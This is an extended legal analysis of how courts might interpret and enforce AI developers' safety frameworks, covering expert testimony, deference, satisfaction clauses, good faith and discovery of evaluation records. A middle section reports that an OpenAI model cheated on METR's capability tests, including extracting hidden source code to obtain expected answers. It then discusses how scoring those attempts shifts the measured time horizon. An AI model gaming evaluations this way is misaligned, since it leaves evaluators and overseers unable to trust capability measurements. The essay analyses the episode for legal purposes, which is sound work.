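The traders in *Frigaliment* testified about how their trade used one word. A case about a safety framework would need witnesses like them, but it would also need a witness to testify about what a model can do. Lawyers on both sides will be tempted to ask that witness whether the developer broke its commitment.

Courts let experts testify about what a technical term means and what tests show, but not about what a document legally requires. Suppose the Attorney General claims that a model reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology and that OpenAI released it without the required safeguards. A biosecurity researcher could explain what people in her field mean by "counterfactual assistance". She could also report, from experiments, how much better novices did with the model than without it. She could not testify that OpenAI had a duty to withhold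 the model, because that is a legal conclusion for the court to reach.

### Why experts may not say who is in breach

The leading case is *Marx v. Diners' Club*, which the federal Second Circuit decided in 1977. Diners' Club had bought a travel business partly with unregistered shares and promised to use its "best efforts" to register them with the SEC if the sellers asked. They asked in April 1969, Diners' Club filed at the end of August, and the registration never took effect. On the last day of a three-week trial, the sellers called Stanley Friedman, a securities lawyer. He told the jury that "best efforts" meant an "absolute, unconditional responsibility" and that none of the company's reasons excused the delay. The jury awarded $533,000.

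Judge Gurfein reversed the award and ordered a new trial. He accepted that Friedman could have described the steps lawyers and companies ordinarily take to register shares. In an earlier case, Friedman had testified that six to eight weeks should have been enough, and a jury can compare a company's conduct with that kind of evidence. But the judge and jury could read the contract and the letters as well as Friedman could, and jurors might think an expert knew more law than the judge. Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert give an opinion on the issue the jury must decide, but only if the opinion is otherwise admissible.

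Friedman had also insisted that the registration should have taken no more than 70 days, because that was the median in an SEC report. The jury then measured damages by the share price on 29 August, 70 days after the date when he thought Diners' Club should have filed. Gurfein thought the median was at most a starting point, since the jury had to decide what was reasonable for this company. An AI developer could make the same objection if it took twelve days to repair a safeguard and an expert testified that the industry's median was ten.

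New York courts follow *Marx*. In a 2017 case about a clause in ISDA's standard derivatives terms, Deutsche Bank offered an expert on what it called market custom. According to the Commercial Division Blog (2017), the appeal court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him. The clause was confusing, but a typical fact-finder could interpret it without technical help. In a 2021 ruling posted on the New York State courts' website, a trial judge let an expert explain industry terms that a layperson would not know, but did not let her discuss the parties' legal obligations. Under this approach, OpenAI could call a security engineer to explain "zero-day exploit" but might not be allowed an expert on "sufficiently minimize", which is vague but not technical.

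Often there will be no jury to mislead. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge alone would therefore decide that part of California's suit against OpenAI. Judges sitting without a jury are often willing to hear experts' legal opinions, but such opinions would still add little to the lawyers' arguments.

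### How judges screen the rest

Rule 702 covers expert evidence in federal courts. The U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) prints it with notes by the committee that drafted it. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the court;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
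- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judging the reliability of an expert's method: whether it can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The Court later extended this reliability screening to experts who are not scientists.

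An expert witness testifying about what a term means may rely mainly on experience. The committee's example is a police officer who explains the code words drug dealers use. An engineer who has spent fifteen years responding to cyberattacks could explain "zero-day" in the same way, but she would have to tell the court how her experience supports the definition, not just state her qualifications and assure the court that she is right.

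Judges scrutinise testimony about measurement more closely, but they decide only whether the method is reliable and leave the question of who is right for trial. Two experts who use competing accepted methods can both testify. The committee wrote in 2000 that excluding expert testimony was the exception. In 2023 it tightened the rule because many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or methods for the jury. It also emphasised that an expert's opinion must not go beyond what the method can support. Suppose an expert finds that a model answers 90% of questions on a virology exam correctly. She could report the score, but a judge might exclude her conclusion that novices could make a virus with the model's help, because the exam did not test laboratory work.

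Rule 702 does not apply in California's state courts, where the Attorney General has sued. The nearest equivalent is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental-implant company claimed lost profits of $220 million to $1.2 billion, based on an expert's comparison with the market leaders. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial court's decision to exclude his testimony as speculative. New York courts still mainly ask whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a novel technique, which could be a difficult test for recently developed AI evaluations.

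### What patent cases add

Courts interpret technical language most often in patent cases. A patent ends with "claims", sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing, and the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on what one or two words in them mean.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Markman v. Westview Instruments, Inc.* (1996) concerned a patented system that tracked clothing through a dry cleaner's and could "maintain an inventory total". Westview's rival product tracked invoices and cash but not clothes. After hearing an expert on the claim's language, a jury found infringement. The trial judge overrode the verdict because he read "inventory" as including the clothes themselves. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the judge should interpret a patent's terms of art, even when experts disagree about them. It reasoned that judges have more training in reading documents and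 are better placed to check whether an expert's definition fits the whole text. The Court also wanted a patent to have the same meaning for everyone it affects.

The Court left open whether this reasoning applies to other kinds of cases. In contract cases, juries still often decide what an ambiguous term means, as one did with "occurrence" in the World Trade Center litigation. In California, interpretation can go to the jury if it depends on which witnesses to believe. But the argument about uniformity fits a public safety framework, since it would be odd if juries in San Francisco and Los Angeles gave "High" different meanings.

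In *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, considered how much weight expert testimony deserves. The patent covered steel wall panels with internal "baffles", and the parties disagreed about whether a baffle could stand at a right angle to the wall. The court told judges to rely first on the claims, the rest of the patent and the record of the inventor's dealings with the Patent Office, and to give less weight to dictionaries and expert testimony. It warned that an expert's report is written for the lawsuit and may be biased, and that each side will pick whatever favours it from an almost unlimited supply of outside material. Relying heavily on such evidence could also change the meaning of a document that the public is entitled to rely on.

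The Federal Circuit still considered experts useful for giving the judge background, explaining how an invention works, checking that the judge has understood the technology as a skilled person would, and proving that a term has a particular meaning in the field. But a court should discount testimony that clearly conflicts with the patent's text.

Most of this ranking makes sense for a public framework, because outsiders can read the framework but not a report that an expert will write three years later. It fits a negotiated contract less well, since under *Thomas Drayage* a California judge must at least consider outside evidence of what the parties meant. A framework also has no equivalent of the Patent Office record. The nearest substitutes are earlier versions of the framework and the developer's reports on its models, which no government examiner has questioned. Patents are also written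 for skilled readers in their field, but OpenAI wrote its framework partly for the public.

Once a trial judge has chosen between experts, the losing side may appeal. Justice Breyer (2015), in *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. et al. v. Sandoz, Inc. et al*, explained which parts of the decision an appeal court should leave alone. Teva's patent covered a way of making Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, with an ingredient that had "a molecular weight of 5 to 9 kilodaltons". The ingredient contains molecules of different sizes, and there are three ways to calculate the weight of such a mixture. Breyer imagined ten molecules, of which four weigh 6 kilodaltons, three weigh 8 and three weigh 9:

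- The weight of the commonest molecule is 6.
- The simple average is 75 ÷ 10 = 7.5.
- An average that gives heavier molecules more influence is higher. Breyer put it at more than 8, but the standard formula gives (4 × 6² + 3 × 8² + 3 × 9²) ÷ 75, or about 7.7.

The slip did not affect the decision, but it shows why a judge might want an expert to check the arithmetic.

Teva said "molecular weight" in the patent meant the weight of the most common molecule. Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, pointed to a graph in the patent. The legend listed one sample's weight as 7.7, but that sample's curve peaked at about 6.8. Teva's expert testified that a skilled reader would expect the peak to shift when someone converted the laboratory data into a curve. Sandoz's expert disagreed, but the trial judge believed Teva's expert.

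Breyer treated that choice as a finding of fact, which an appeal court may overturn only for clear error. The appeal court decides afresh what the patent means in light of that finding, because that is a question of law. Two justices dissented because they thought interpreting a patent involved no findings of fact in the relevant sense. Teva won, but the Federal Circuit later held the claim too indefinite anyway.

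This part of patent law applies easily to contracts, because Breyer took it partly from how contract law treats trade usage. If a federal judge found that AI evaluators in 2026 counted cheating as failure when they measured a model's abilities, an appeals court would normally accept the finding, but it would decide for itself whether a particular agreement used the evaluators' meaning.

### Three readings for one model

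That choice of scoring rule made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model can run.

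Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR published the result under three ways of treating these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
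| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Suppose an AI supplier promises a bank that any model with "a METR 50% time horizon above 15 hours" will get an outside security review before delivery. The supplier delivers Sol without a review, and the bank sues.

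The bank's expert would say that 11.3 hours is too low, because the standard method treats every task on which Sol cheated as one it could not have solved honestly. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, far above the threshold. She would be wise not to rely on the 270-hour figure. METR considers it well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, so a federal judge would probably exclude an opinion that Sol's horizon was that long.

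The supplier's expert would reply that METR already counted cheating as failure, and the contract refers to METR's measure. The interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is consistent with METR's view that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

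A judge could decide this case without knowing Sol's true time horizon. Because the contract names METR, she could find that it adopts METR's standard scoring method, which would make 11.3 hours the relevant estimate. The bank has to prove that the horizon was more likely than not above 15 hours. That is possible, since the interval reaches 40 hours, but the bank would probably lose because it has no reliable evidence that a horizon above 15 hours is likely.

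Different wording could change the result. If the supplier had promised to establish, before delivering each model, that it was below 15 hours, the supplier would probably lose on the same evidence, because METR would not vouch for any of the figures. If the threshold were 4 hours, the bank would have a strong case, because all three estimates and the lower ends of both intervals are above 4.

The contract might instead cover any model that "can complete tasks that take a skilled person 15 hours", without mentioning METR. As in *Højgaard*, the ability would then matter more than the test, and either side could run a better test. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An expert could therefore close the known loopholes, change the instructions and have engineers check each solution by hand. She would need the version of the model that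 the supplier delivered, so the bank should ask the court early to order the supplier to preserve it.

METR also gave its opinion that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A METR researcher could probably testify to this if she explained how she understood the threshold. But the opinion rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and a lawyer cross-examining her would ask how much of this evidence METR had checked.

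### Who could testify

Outside evaluators such as METR are the obvious witnesses. They did their work before the lawsuit, which the drafters of Rule 702 treat as a sign of reliability, and they may have had access that other researchers lack. For example, OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol described as "railfree" and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.

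As conditions of that access, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result of their review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR published a similar notice with its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These conditions would give the other side a good reason to ask a METR witness what was left out, though they would not disqualify the witness. A court can order disclosure of confidential material and restrict who sees it.

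METR's post might not be admissible by itself, because it is an out-of-court statement. Another expert could still rely on it under Rule 703 if experts in the field reasonably rely on such reports, but she would have to form her own opinion, not just repeat METR's conclusions.

Witnesses from government institutes would look more neutral. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models, mostly under voluntary arrangements with developers. However, a private claimant might be unable to make their staff testify. Under *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), US federal departments can instruct employees not to comply with a subpoena without permission, and a California court cannot simply order a researcher in London to attend. Government witnesses can also have conflicts of interest, especially if their government buys the developer's products or depends on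 its cooperation.

Former employees may know most about what happened, and they do not always need to qualify as experts. Under the notes in the U.S. Code, a witness can give ordinary testimony based on what she learned through her position in a business. In *United States v. Dupree* (2015), excerpted by the legal-research company Alexi, the Second Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert on the parties' obligations under a loan agreement. The bank officer who had negotiated the agreement could still give his own understanding of its terms. A former OpenAI evaluator could likewise describe how her team scored cheating and what it told management. She would need to qualify as an expert to say whether that method was scientifically sound. The other side would ask about any shares she still held and how she left the company.

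### Help for the judge

A judge who finds the experts hard to follow can ask for more explanation before trial. The notes in the U.S. Code mention pretrial hearings on expert evidence. They also mention *Claar v. Burlington Northern* (1994), in which the trial court ordered experts to submit a series of affidavits explaining their reasoning. The court excluded testimony from experts who had not considered other obvious causes of the plaintiffs' injuries.

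Some judges hold tutorials in which both sides teach them the science. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held one in March 2018, in a climate-change lawsuit against oil companies. Chevron's lawyer largely accepted the findings of the United Nations' climate panel, which showed that much of the basic science was not in dispute. Joint expert sessions, common in Australia and available in England, can narrow a dispute further. Experts for both sides give evidence together, answer the judge's questions and respond to each other. The experts on Sol would probably agree on which attempts involved cheating and on the arithmetic, and disagree only about how to score those attempts.

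Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an independent expert. Both sides may question the expert and normally have to pay the expert's fees. California's Evidence Code has a similar provision. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a copyright case about whether one company's rewritten software was still too similar to another's, the trial judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT. Computer Associates argued on appeal that the judge had relied on Davis too heavily. The Second Circuit disagreed because Davis had helped the judge understand the programs, but the judge had made the decision himself. A neutral expert would be especially useful for rerunning a disputed AI evaluation, although it may be hard to find one who has never worked for a large developer or received money from one.

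Judges can also appoint a special master to do a defined part of the court's work, such as supervising the exchange of confidential documents. But *United States v. Microsoft* (1998) limits what a judge can delegate without the parties' consent. Microsoft had agreed to a court order that restricted how it sold Windows but let it develop "integrated products". The government claimed that bundling Internet Explorer with Windows 95 broke the order. The trial judge asked Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to hear the dispute and propose findings and legal conclusions. The appeals court in Washington made the judge withdraw the appointment, because interpreting the order was his job and the case's technical complexity did not justify delegating it. A federal judge could therefore have a master supervise secure testing of an OpenAI model, but would have to decide personally what "Critical" means.

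## Review a judgement the developer reserved to itself

A developer may object that a judge should not decide whether a model reached "Critical", because the framework leaves that decision to the developer. The objection is most plausible where the developer has published a procedure for making the decision, as OpenAI has.

### OpenAI's procedure

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company.

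The scores are only part of the evidence. A finding that a model has reached a threshold "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test methods were. SAG can find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it did not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

SAG only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes all final decisions and can make them without SAG. Leadership also appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The board can reverse a decision by leadership, but nobody outside the company and its board has to approve it.

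OpenAI writes that SAG may find a threshold not crossed "if the scalable evaluations did not cross their indicative thresholds", but it does not list a power to clear a model whose scores exceeded them. A claimant could argue that SAG must then either accept the result or order a deep dive. OpenAI would answer that it lists only what SAG's next steps "can include", and that holistic judgement would mean little if it could never correct a misleading score.

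In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI repeats the holistic test and adds that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. A court would probably not read this description of past practice as a promise. But if OpenAI departed from the practice for a later model, the Attorney General would ask why. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, whereas under the Preparedness Framework SAG receives a report on every covered model. The difference could just be loose drafting. If it means that SAG's review is now optional, OpenAI is no longer following its published procedure.

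### The model's ability or OpenAI's conclusion

The commitment could mean "we will act if the model is dangerous" or "we will act if we conclude that it is". Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% on a hacking test as a sign of High capability, and a model scores 68%. The developer's advisory group concludes that the score is inflated because some of the tasks were in the model's training data, and leadership releases the model without the High safeguards. A year later, outside researchers use new tasks to show that the model had High capability all along.

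If the commitment depends on the model's ability, the researchers' results largely prove a breach, leaving only a dispute about what the developer could have known at the time. If it depends on the developer's conclusion, the claimant has to show a flaw in how the developer reached it.

The wording usually decides between these readings. Phrases such as "if we determine" or "in our judgement" make the developer's conclusion the trigger, while "reaches" or "has" makes the model's actual capability the trigger. OpenAI mostly words its main duties the second way, as in "Covered systems that reach High capability must have safeguards" before deployment. Elsewhere it makes its own opinion the trigger, as when it says it will work with outside evaluators "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing". A court would ask why OpenAI wrote "if we deem" there and not in the sentence about safeguards.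 OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards for a model that seems likely to cross a threshold "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made", which suggests that crossing a threshold and finding that a model has crossed it are different events.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that it published a procedure for making these findings and gave its leadership the final decision, which would be odd if a court could simply make the findings again. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's public summary, states both that systems that reach High "must have" safeguards and that SAG's guidance goes to leadership for final decisions. A later statement by Sam Altman, the CEO, favours this reply. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote in August that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping"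 safety work. But he wrote this during a controversy, 16 months after the framework came out, so it is weak evidence of what the framework means.

A court would probably decide for itself what "High" means, because OpenAI never reserved the power to interpret its thresholds. OpenAI did give SAG the final word when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, so it could have reserved this question too. The court would probably defer somewhat to how OpenAI applied the definition of "High" to a particular model's results. It would defer more to Google DeepMind, because Google DeepMind's framework expressly makes release depend on an internal finding.

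### Satisfaction clauses

How much discretion a court allows depends on the kind of judgement involved. The closest contract cases concern satisfaction clauses, under which a party must perform only if it is satisfied with something.

In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a property developer agreed to buy land next to his planned shopping centre for $57,500, on condition that his broker obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out and argued that the buyer had promised nothing, since he could always claim to be dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court held the contract binding. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied if the clause concerns commercial quality or mechanical usefulness, but only whether the party's dissatisfaction is honest if it concerns taste or personal judgement. The court applied the honesty test to the leases because whether a lease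 is satisfactory depends on too many factors for a reasonable-person test to work.

*Morin v. Baystone* (1983), decided by the federal Seventh Circuit under Indiana law, reached the opposite result on wording that looked more favourable to the deciding party. Morin put up aluminium walls for an extension to a General Motors factory. The contract made the work subject to the owner's final approval and said that decisions on "artistic effect" were final. General Motors' representative looked at the siding in bright sunlight from a sharp angle, thought the finish uneven and rejected it. Judge Posner upheld a verdict for Morin because the jury could ask whether a reasonable owner would have rejected the siding. He reasoned that the wall was for a factory and the specified finish was hard to match exactly, and he doubted that Morin had meant to let the owner reject the work on taste alone. He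 accepted that parties could choose the more lenient test if they made that clear.

In both cases, as under a safety framework, the party making the judgement could escape its own obligation by reaching a convenient answer. Engineers can test whether a model can attack reasonably hardened targets, so that question is close to one of mechanical usefulness. *Morin* therefore suggests that OpenAI's finding would have to be reasonable as well as honest. Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is more like the question in *Mattei*, because the answer depends on who will have access, how often the safeguards fail and what other companies have released. OpenAI would argue that the words "holistic judgment" mean the honesty test applies to both questions. The phrase helps OpenAI, but it describes how the company weighs evidence and doesn't establish that an unreasonable result would stand.

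### Good faith and rationality

Honesty may not be enough even under the more lenient test. In New York, a party that has discretion under a contract also promises not to use it arbitrarily or irrationally. *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995) applied that rule to a testing organisation. Brian Dalton took the SAT, a college entrance exam, twice in 1991, and his combined score rose by 410 points. The testing service had reserved the right to cancel a score if it believed there was reason to question whether the score was valid. Its handwriting examiners thought different people had filled in the two answer sheets. Dalton sent medical evidence that he had been ill at the first test and a statement from a supervisor who remembered him at the second, but the service made no real effort to evaluate either.

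New York's highest court held that this broke the contract. It ordered the service to consider Dalton's material in good faith, but not to release the score. If a claimant proved that OpenAI had ignored a worrying laboratory study, a court might likewise order the company to reconsider the finding without ruling that the model was High.

The English test is similar. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's chief engineer disappeared in the Atlantic. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, "in the opinion of the Company", his own wilful act had caused his death. BP's internal inquiry concluded that suicide was the most likely explanation, and a manager refused payment based on its report. The UK Supreme Court held that such a decision must be one a rational employer could reach, and that the employer must consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. By three votes to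 two, it found that BP had not met this test. Suicide is inherently unlikely, so BP needed strong evidence for it, and the manager had adopted a report written to improve safety at sea without asking whether it was good enough for deciding the widow's claim.

An AI company could make the same mistake. Suppose its engineers run a quick test of whether a model helps customers' security teams, and its leaders later rely on the result to declare that the model is below a cyberattack threshold. The leaders may honestly believe the declaration, but they never considered whether the test could support it. English courts tend to be stricter with employers than with commercial parties of equal bargaining power, so a business customer might get less help from *Braganza* than the widow did.

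These are contract rules, so the Attorney General would have to argue that SB 53 has the same effect, and that a developer does not "comply with" a framework that describes a holistic judgement if it never makes that judgement or makes it dishonestly. That argument should succeed. *Omnicare* governs the separate question of whether a developer misled investors by stating an opinion.

### When discretion leaves no promise

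A promise to add safeguards "if we feel like it" is illusory, because the company has not given up any freedom. The promise is no longer illusory if the condition is "if we conclude that the model is High", since the company then has to form an honest view and act on it. Courts often imply a duty of good faith to keep a vague promise from being illusory, but they are reluctant to do so when clear words contradict that duty.

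In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a company had transferred rights in Tom Waits's recordings to Warner, which could market them or choose not to. Warner turned down a licensing request because Waits objected. The California Court of Appeal refused to imply a duty to market the recordings in good faith. Warner had expressly reserved the right to do nothing, and its guaranteed payments kept the contract from being illusory even without that duty.

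OpenAI comes closest to this line when it gives leadership the power of "accepting any residual risks". But it also says that Critical systems "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, so a court would probably decide that leadership may accept only the risk that remains once the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise the CEO could release a Critical model with hardly any safeguards by accepting whatever risk was left, which would make "must" meaningless.

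SB 53 would still apply to a developer whose promise was illusory, because the act requires a framework whether or not anyone has a contract. If the developer had reserved complete freedom to decide, it would be hard to prove that it broke its framework, but the Attorney General could argue instead that the framework did not explain, as the act requires, how the company sets and assesses thresholds.

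### Deference to agencies and to private drafters

OpenAI might argue that a court should defer to its reading of "High" because it wrote the definition and understands the technology. Federal agencies sometimes win with a similar argument about their own regulations.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerned a Vietnam veteran whose disability benefits depended on whether certain service records were "relevant" under a rule of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The US Supreme Court kept deference to an agency's reading of its own rules but limited it. A judge must first use every ordinary tool of interpretation and may defer only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position and draw on its expertise. It must also be a considered judgement, not one adopted for the lawsuit. The Court sent the case back because the lower court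 had deferred too quickly.

A private drafter has a weaker claim to deference than an agency. The Court based deference on a presumption that Congress wants the agency to resolve ambiguities in its rules. California's legislature let developers write their own frameworks, but it gave enforcement to the Attorney General, and nothing in SB 53 gives a developer the authority to decide what its framework means. Agencies also answer to elected officials and usually consult the public before they make a rule. OpenAI does neither, and it earns money if a model falls below a threshold. It has real expertise, but it can offer that expertise through witnesses whom the other side can question.

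Employee benefit plans are the best counterexample. Under *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), federal courts defer to a plan administrator's reading if the plan gives it discretion to interpret the terms. A developer could copy such a clause into its framework, but courts would still count its financial interest against it. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against an insurer that both decided disability claims and paid them. The insurer had encouraged a claimant to tell the Social Security Administration that she could not work, benefited when she succeeded, and then found that she could work. It had also stressed one medical report that favoured denying the claim and failed to give its own experts all the others. California has since banned these discretion clauses in disability and life insurance, and it could do the same for safety frameworks.

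### Decisions given to outsiders

The conflict of interest is smaller if someone other than the developer decides. Under an expert determination clause, the parties appoint a specialist to settle a technical question and agree to accept the answer. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), the price of a company depended partly on its sales, and an independent accounting firm decided which transactions counted. The English Court of Appeal held that the accountants had answered the question the parties put to them, so it would not reopen the decision even if the answer was mistaken.

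A court may still decide what a technical term means. In *Mercury Communications v Director General of Telecommunications* (1996), a regulator had to set the terms on which Mercury would pay to use British Telecom's network, applying the phrase "fully allocated costs" in British Telecom's licence. The House of Lords held that a court could interpret the phrase, because the regulator only had power to apply its correct meaning. If an AI contract says that an outside evaluator will finally determine "whether the model has reached High", the evaluator's view of the model will usually stand, but a court may still correct the evaluator's understanding of "High". Parties who want the evaluator to decide both questions should say so in the contract.

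The derivatives industry went further after disputes such as *Eternity Global*. Since 2009, committees set up by ISDA have ruled on credit events for the whole market. Each committee originally had fifteen voting members, ten from dealers and five from investors. Most major questions required twelve votes to settle, and those that fell short went to three outside reviewers.

On 1 March 2012, the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred in Greece. On 9 March, after Greece used collective action clauses to force its debt exchange on bondholders who had refused it, the committee ruled unanimously that one had. The committee dealt with the change in the facts within eight days of its first ruling, whereas Eternity was still arguing about "mandatory transfer" years after Argentina's exchange.

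Committee members may trade the swaps they rule on, but this conflict of interest is less serious than it looks because dealers both buy and sell protection, and the investors' interests vary. A committee of AI developers would lack that balance, since all of them would prefer high thresholds. It would need members who lose money when a dangerous model gets through, such as insurers and large customers.

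### OpenAI, Microsoft and artificial general intelligence

OpenAI has agreed to submit a technical finding to outsiders. Its partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's licence, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The Information reported in December 2024 that the contract used a more concrete test, a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, and left the declaration to the board's "reasonable discretion". If the report was right, Microsoft could have challenged an honest but unreasonable declaration.

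On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Much still depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and the exclusivity of its Azure cloud service both lasted until AGI. But Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Willison, a programmer who collected the clause's successive wordings, quotes a term under which Microsoft's rights to research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

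The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the companies dropped the AGI clause when they renegotiated in April 2026. On 27 February, they had said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Under the new agreement, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider and pays Microsoft royalties through 2030. As far as is known, OpenAI did not declare AGI before the clause was dropped, so the panel never had a declaration to verify.

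The panel would be a poor model for safety thresholds unless it had the power to open a review itself. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so a panel that checked its declarations was a useful restraint. But a developer gains from *not* declaring a model High or Critical, so a panel that could act only after a declaration would never see the cases where the developer should have made one and didn't.

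### Records that would test good faith

Without an outside panel, a claimant has to prove bad faith or irrationality largely from the developer's own files. The Attorney General can subpoena those files, and a private claimant can demand them once a lawsuit is under way. Legal advice is normally privileged, but test results do not become privileged just because someone sent them to a lawyer.

The first documents to request are the Capabilities Report and the raw results behind it. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI undertakes to document relevant reports to SAG, along with SAG's decision and reasoning. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it also undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. If those documents did not exist, that would itself suggest non-compliance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases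 for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, went further, saying that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A court would compare the summary that leadership saw with the full results, because selective reporting was part of the problem in *Glenn*.

Dissents may be harder to find. SAG's chair can decide for the group, so a formal decision need not show who disagreed, and a claimant would also want drafts and messages. Some disagreements become public. reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, relaying CNBC, describes a letter that three departing researchers sent to OpenAI's board and safety committees in 2026. They urged the company to pause developing models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that their departure was related to their safety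 concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle. In the letter as reported, the researchers do not accuse OpenAI of a false threshold finding, so it would help a claimant only if leadership had received the same warning about a particular model and ignored it. Because disagreement is normal when people exercise judgement, leadership's failure to read or answer a serious objection would be much better evidence than the disagreement itself.

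A court would also need to know who did the assessment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Staff lists and job descriptions from the time would probably settle the point.

Timing can show whether the developer really made a decision. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week, and that some employees complained the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. OpenAI admitted that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. A short test can still be adequate, but in the example of the model that scored 68%, a court would be suspicious if the result arrived on Monday, the launch was set for Thursday, and nobody mentioned leaked tasks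 until Wednesday.

It would be more suspicious still if the developer had responded to the 68% by raising its indicative threshold from 60% to 70%. OpenAI says it sets these scores in advance, so dated copies would show whether the threshold had changed. Changes can have good reasons, and a developer can protect itself by recording them openly. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a dated log showing that the company updated some alignment evaluations after release and published the model's results on the new versions. The rewrite of the whole Preparedness Framework calls for the same care. Constantin reports OpenAI's view that the document no longer fits the systems it is building. That may well be true, but a court would still want to know which models were close to a threshold when the criteria changed.

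A court can compare a developer's judgement with its earlier findings. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, in November 2026 OpenAI gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, after rating the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber High. If a later model matched GPT-6 Cyber on the same tests and OpenAI rated it only High, the company would have to explain the difference.

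## Settle remaining doubt or find the term too vague

A judge may still be unsure what a term means after applying the definitions and hearing the experts. If more than one reasonable meaning remains, courts have rules for choosing between them. If the words are too vague to apply at all, a court can refuse to enforce them, though courts seldom do so in contract cases.

### When two meanings survive

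Under the rule of contra proferentem, courts resolve remaining ambiguity against the party that drafted the words. Section 206 of the *Restatement* states this as a general preference. Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, courts are to read uncertain language "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". The drafter could have written more clearly, and without the rule, a drafter could gain by writing vaguely and choosing a meaning later.

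For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI's 2021 baseline includes early language models. Excluding them lowers the baseline, so a new model reaches the High threshold more easily and OpenAI has to add safeguards sooner. A court that found both readings reasonable, and had no other way to choose, would adopt the reading that excludes them.

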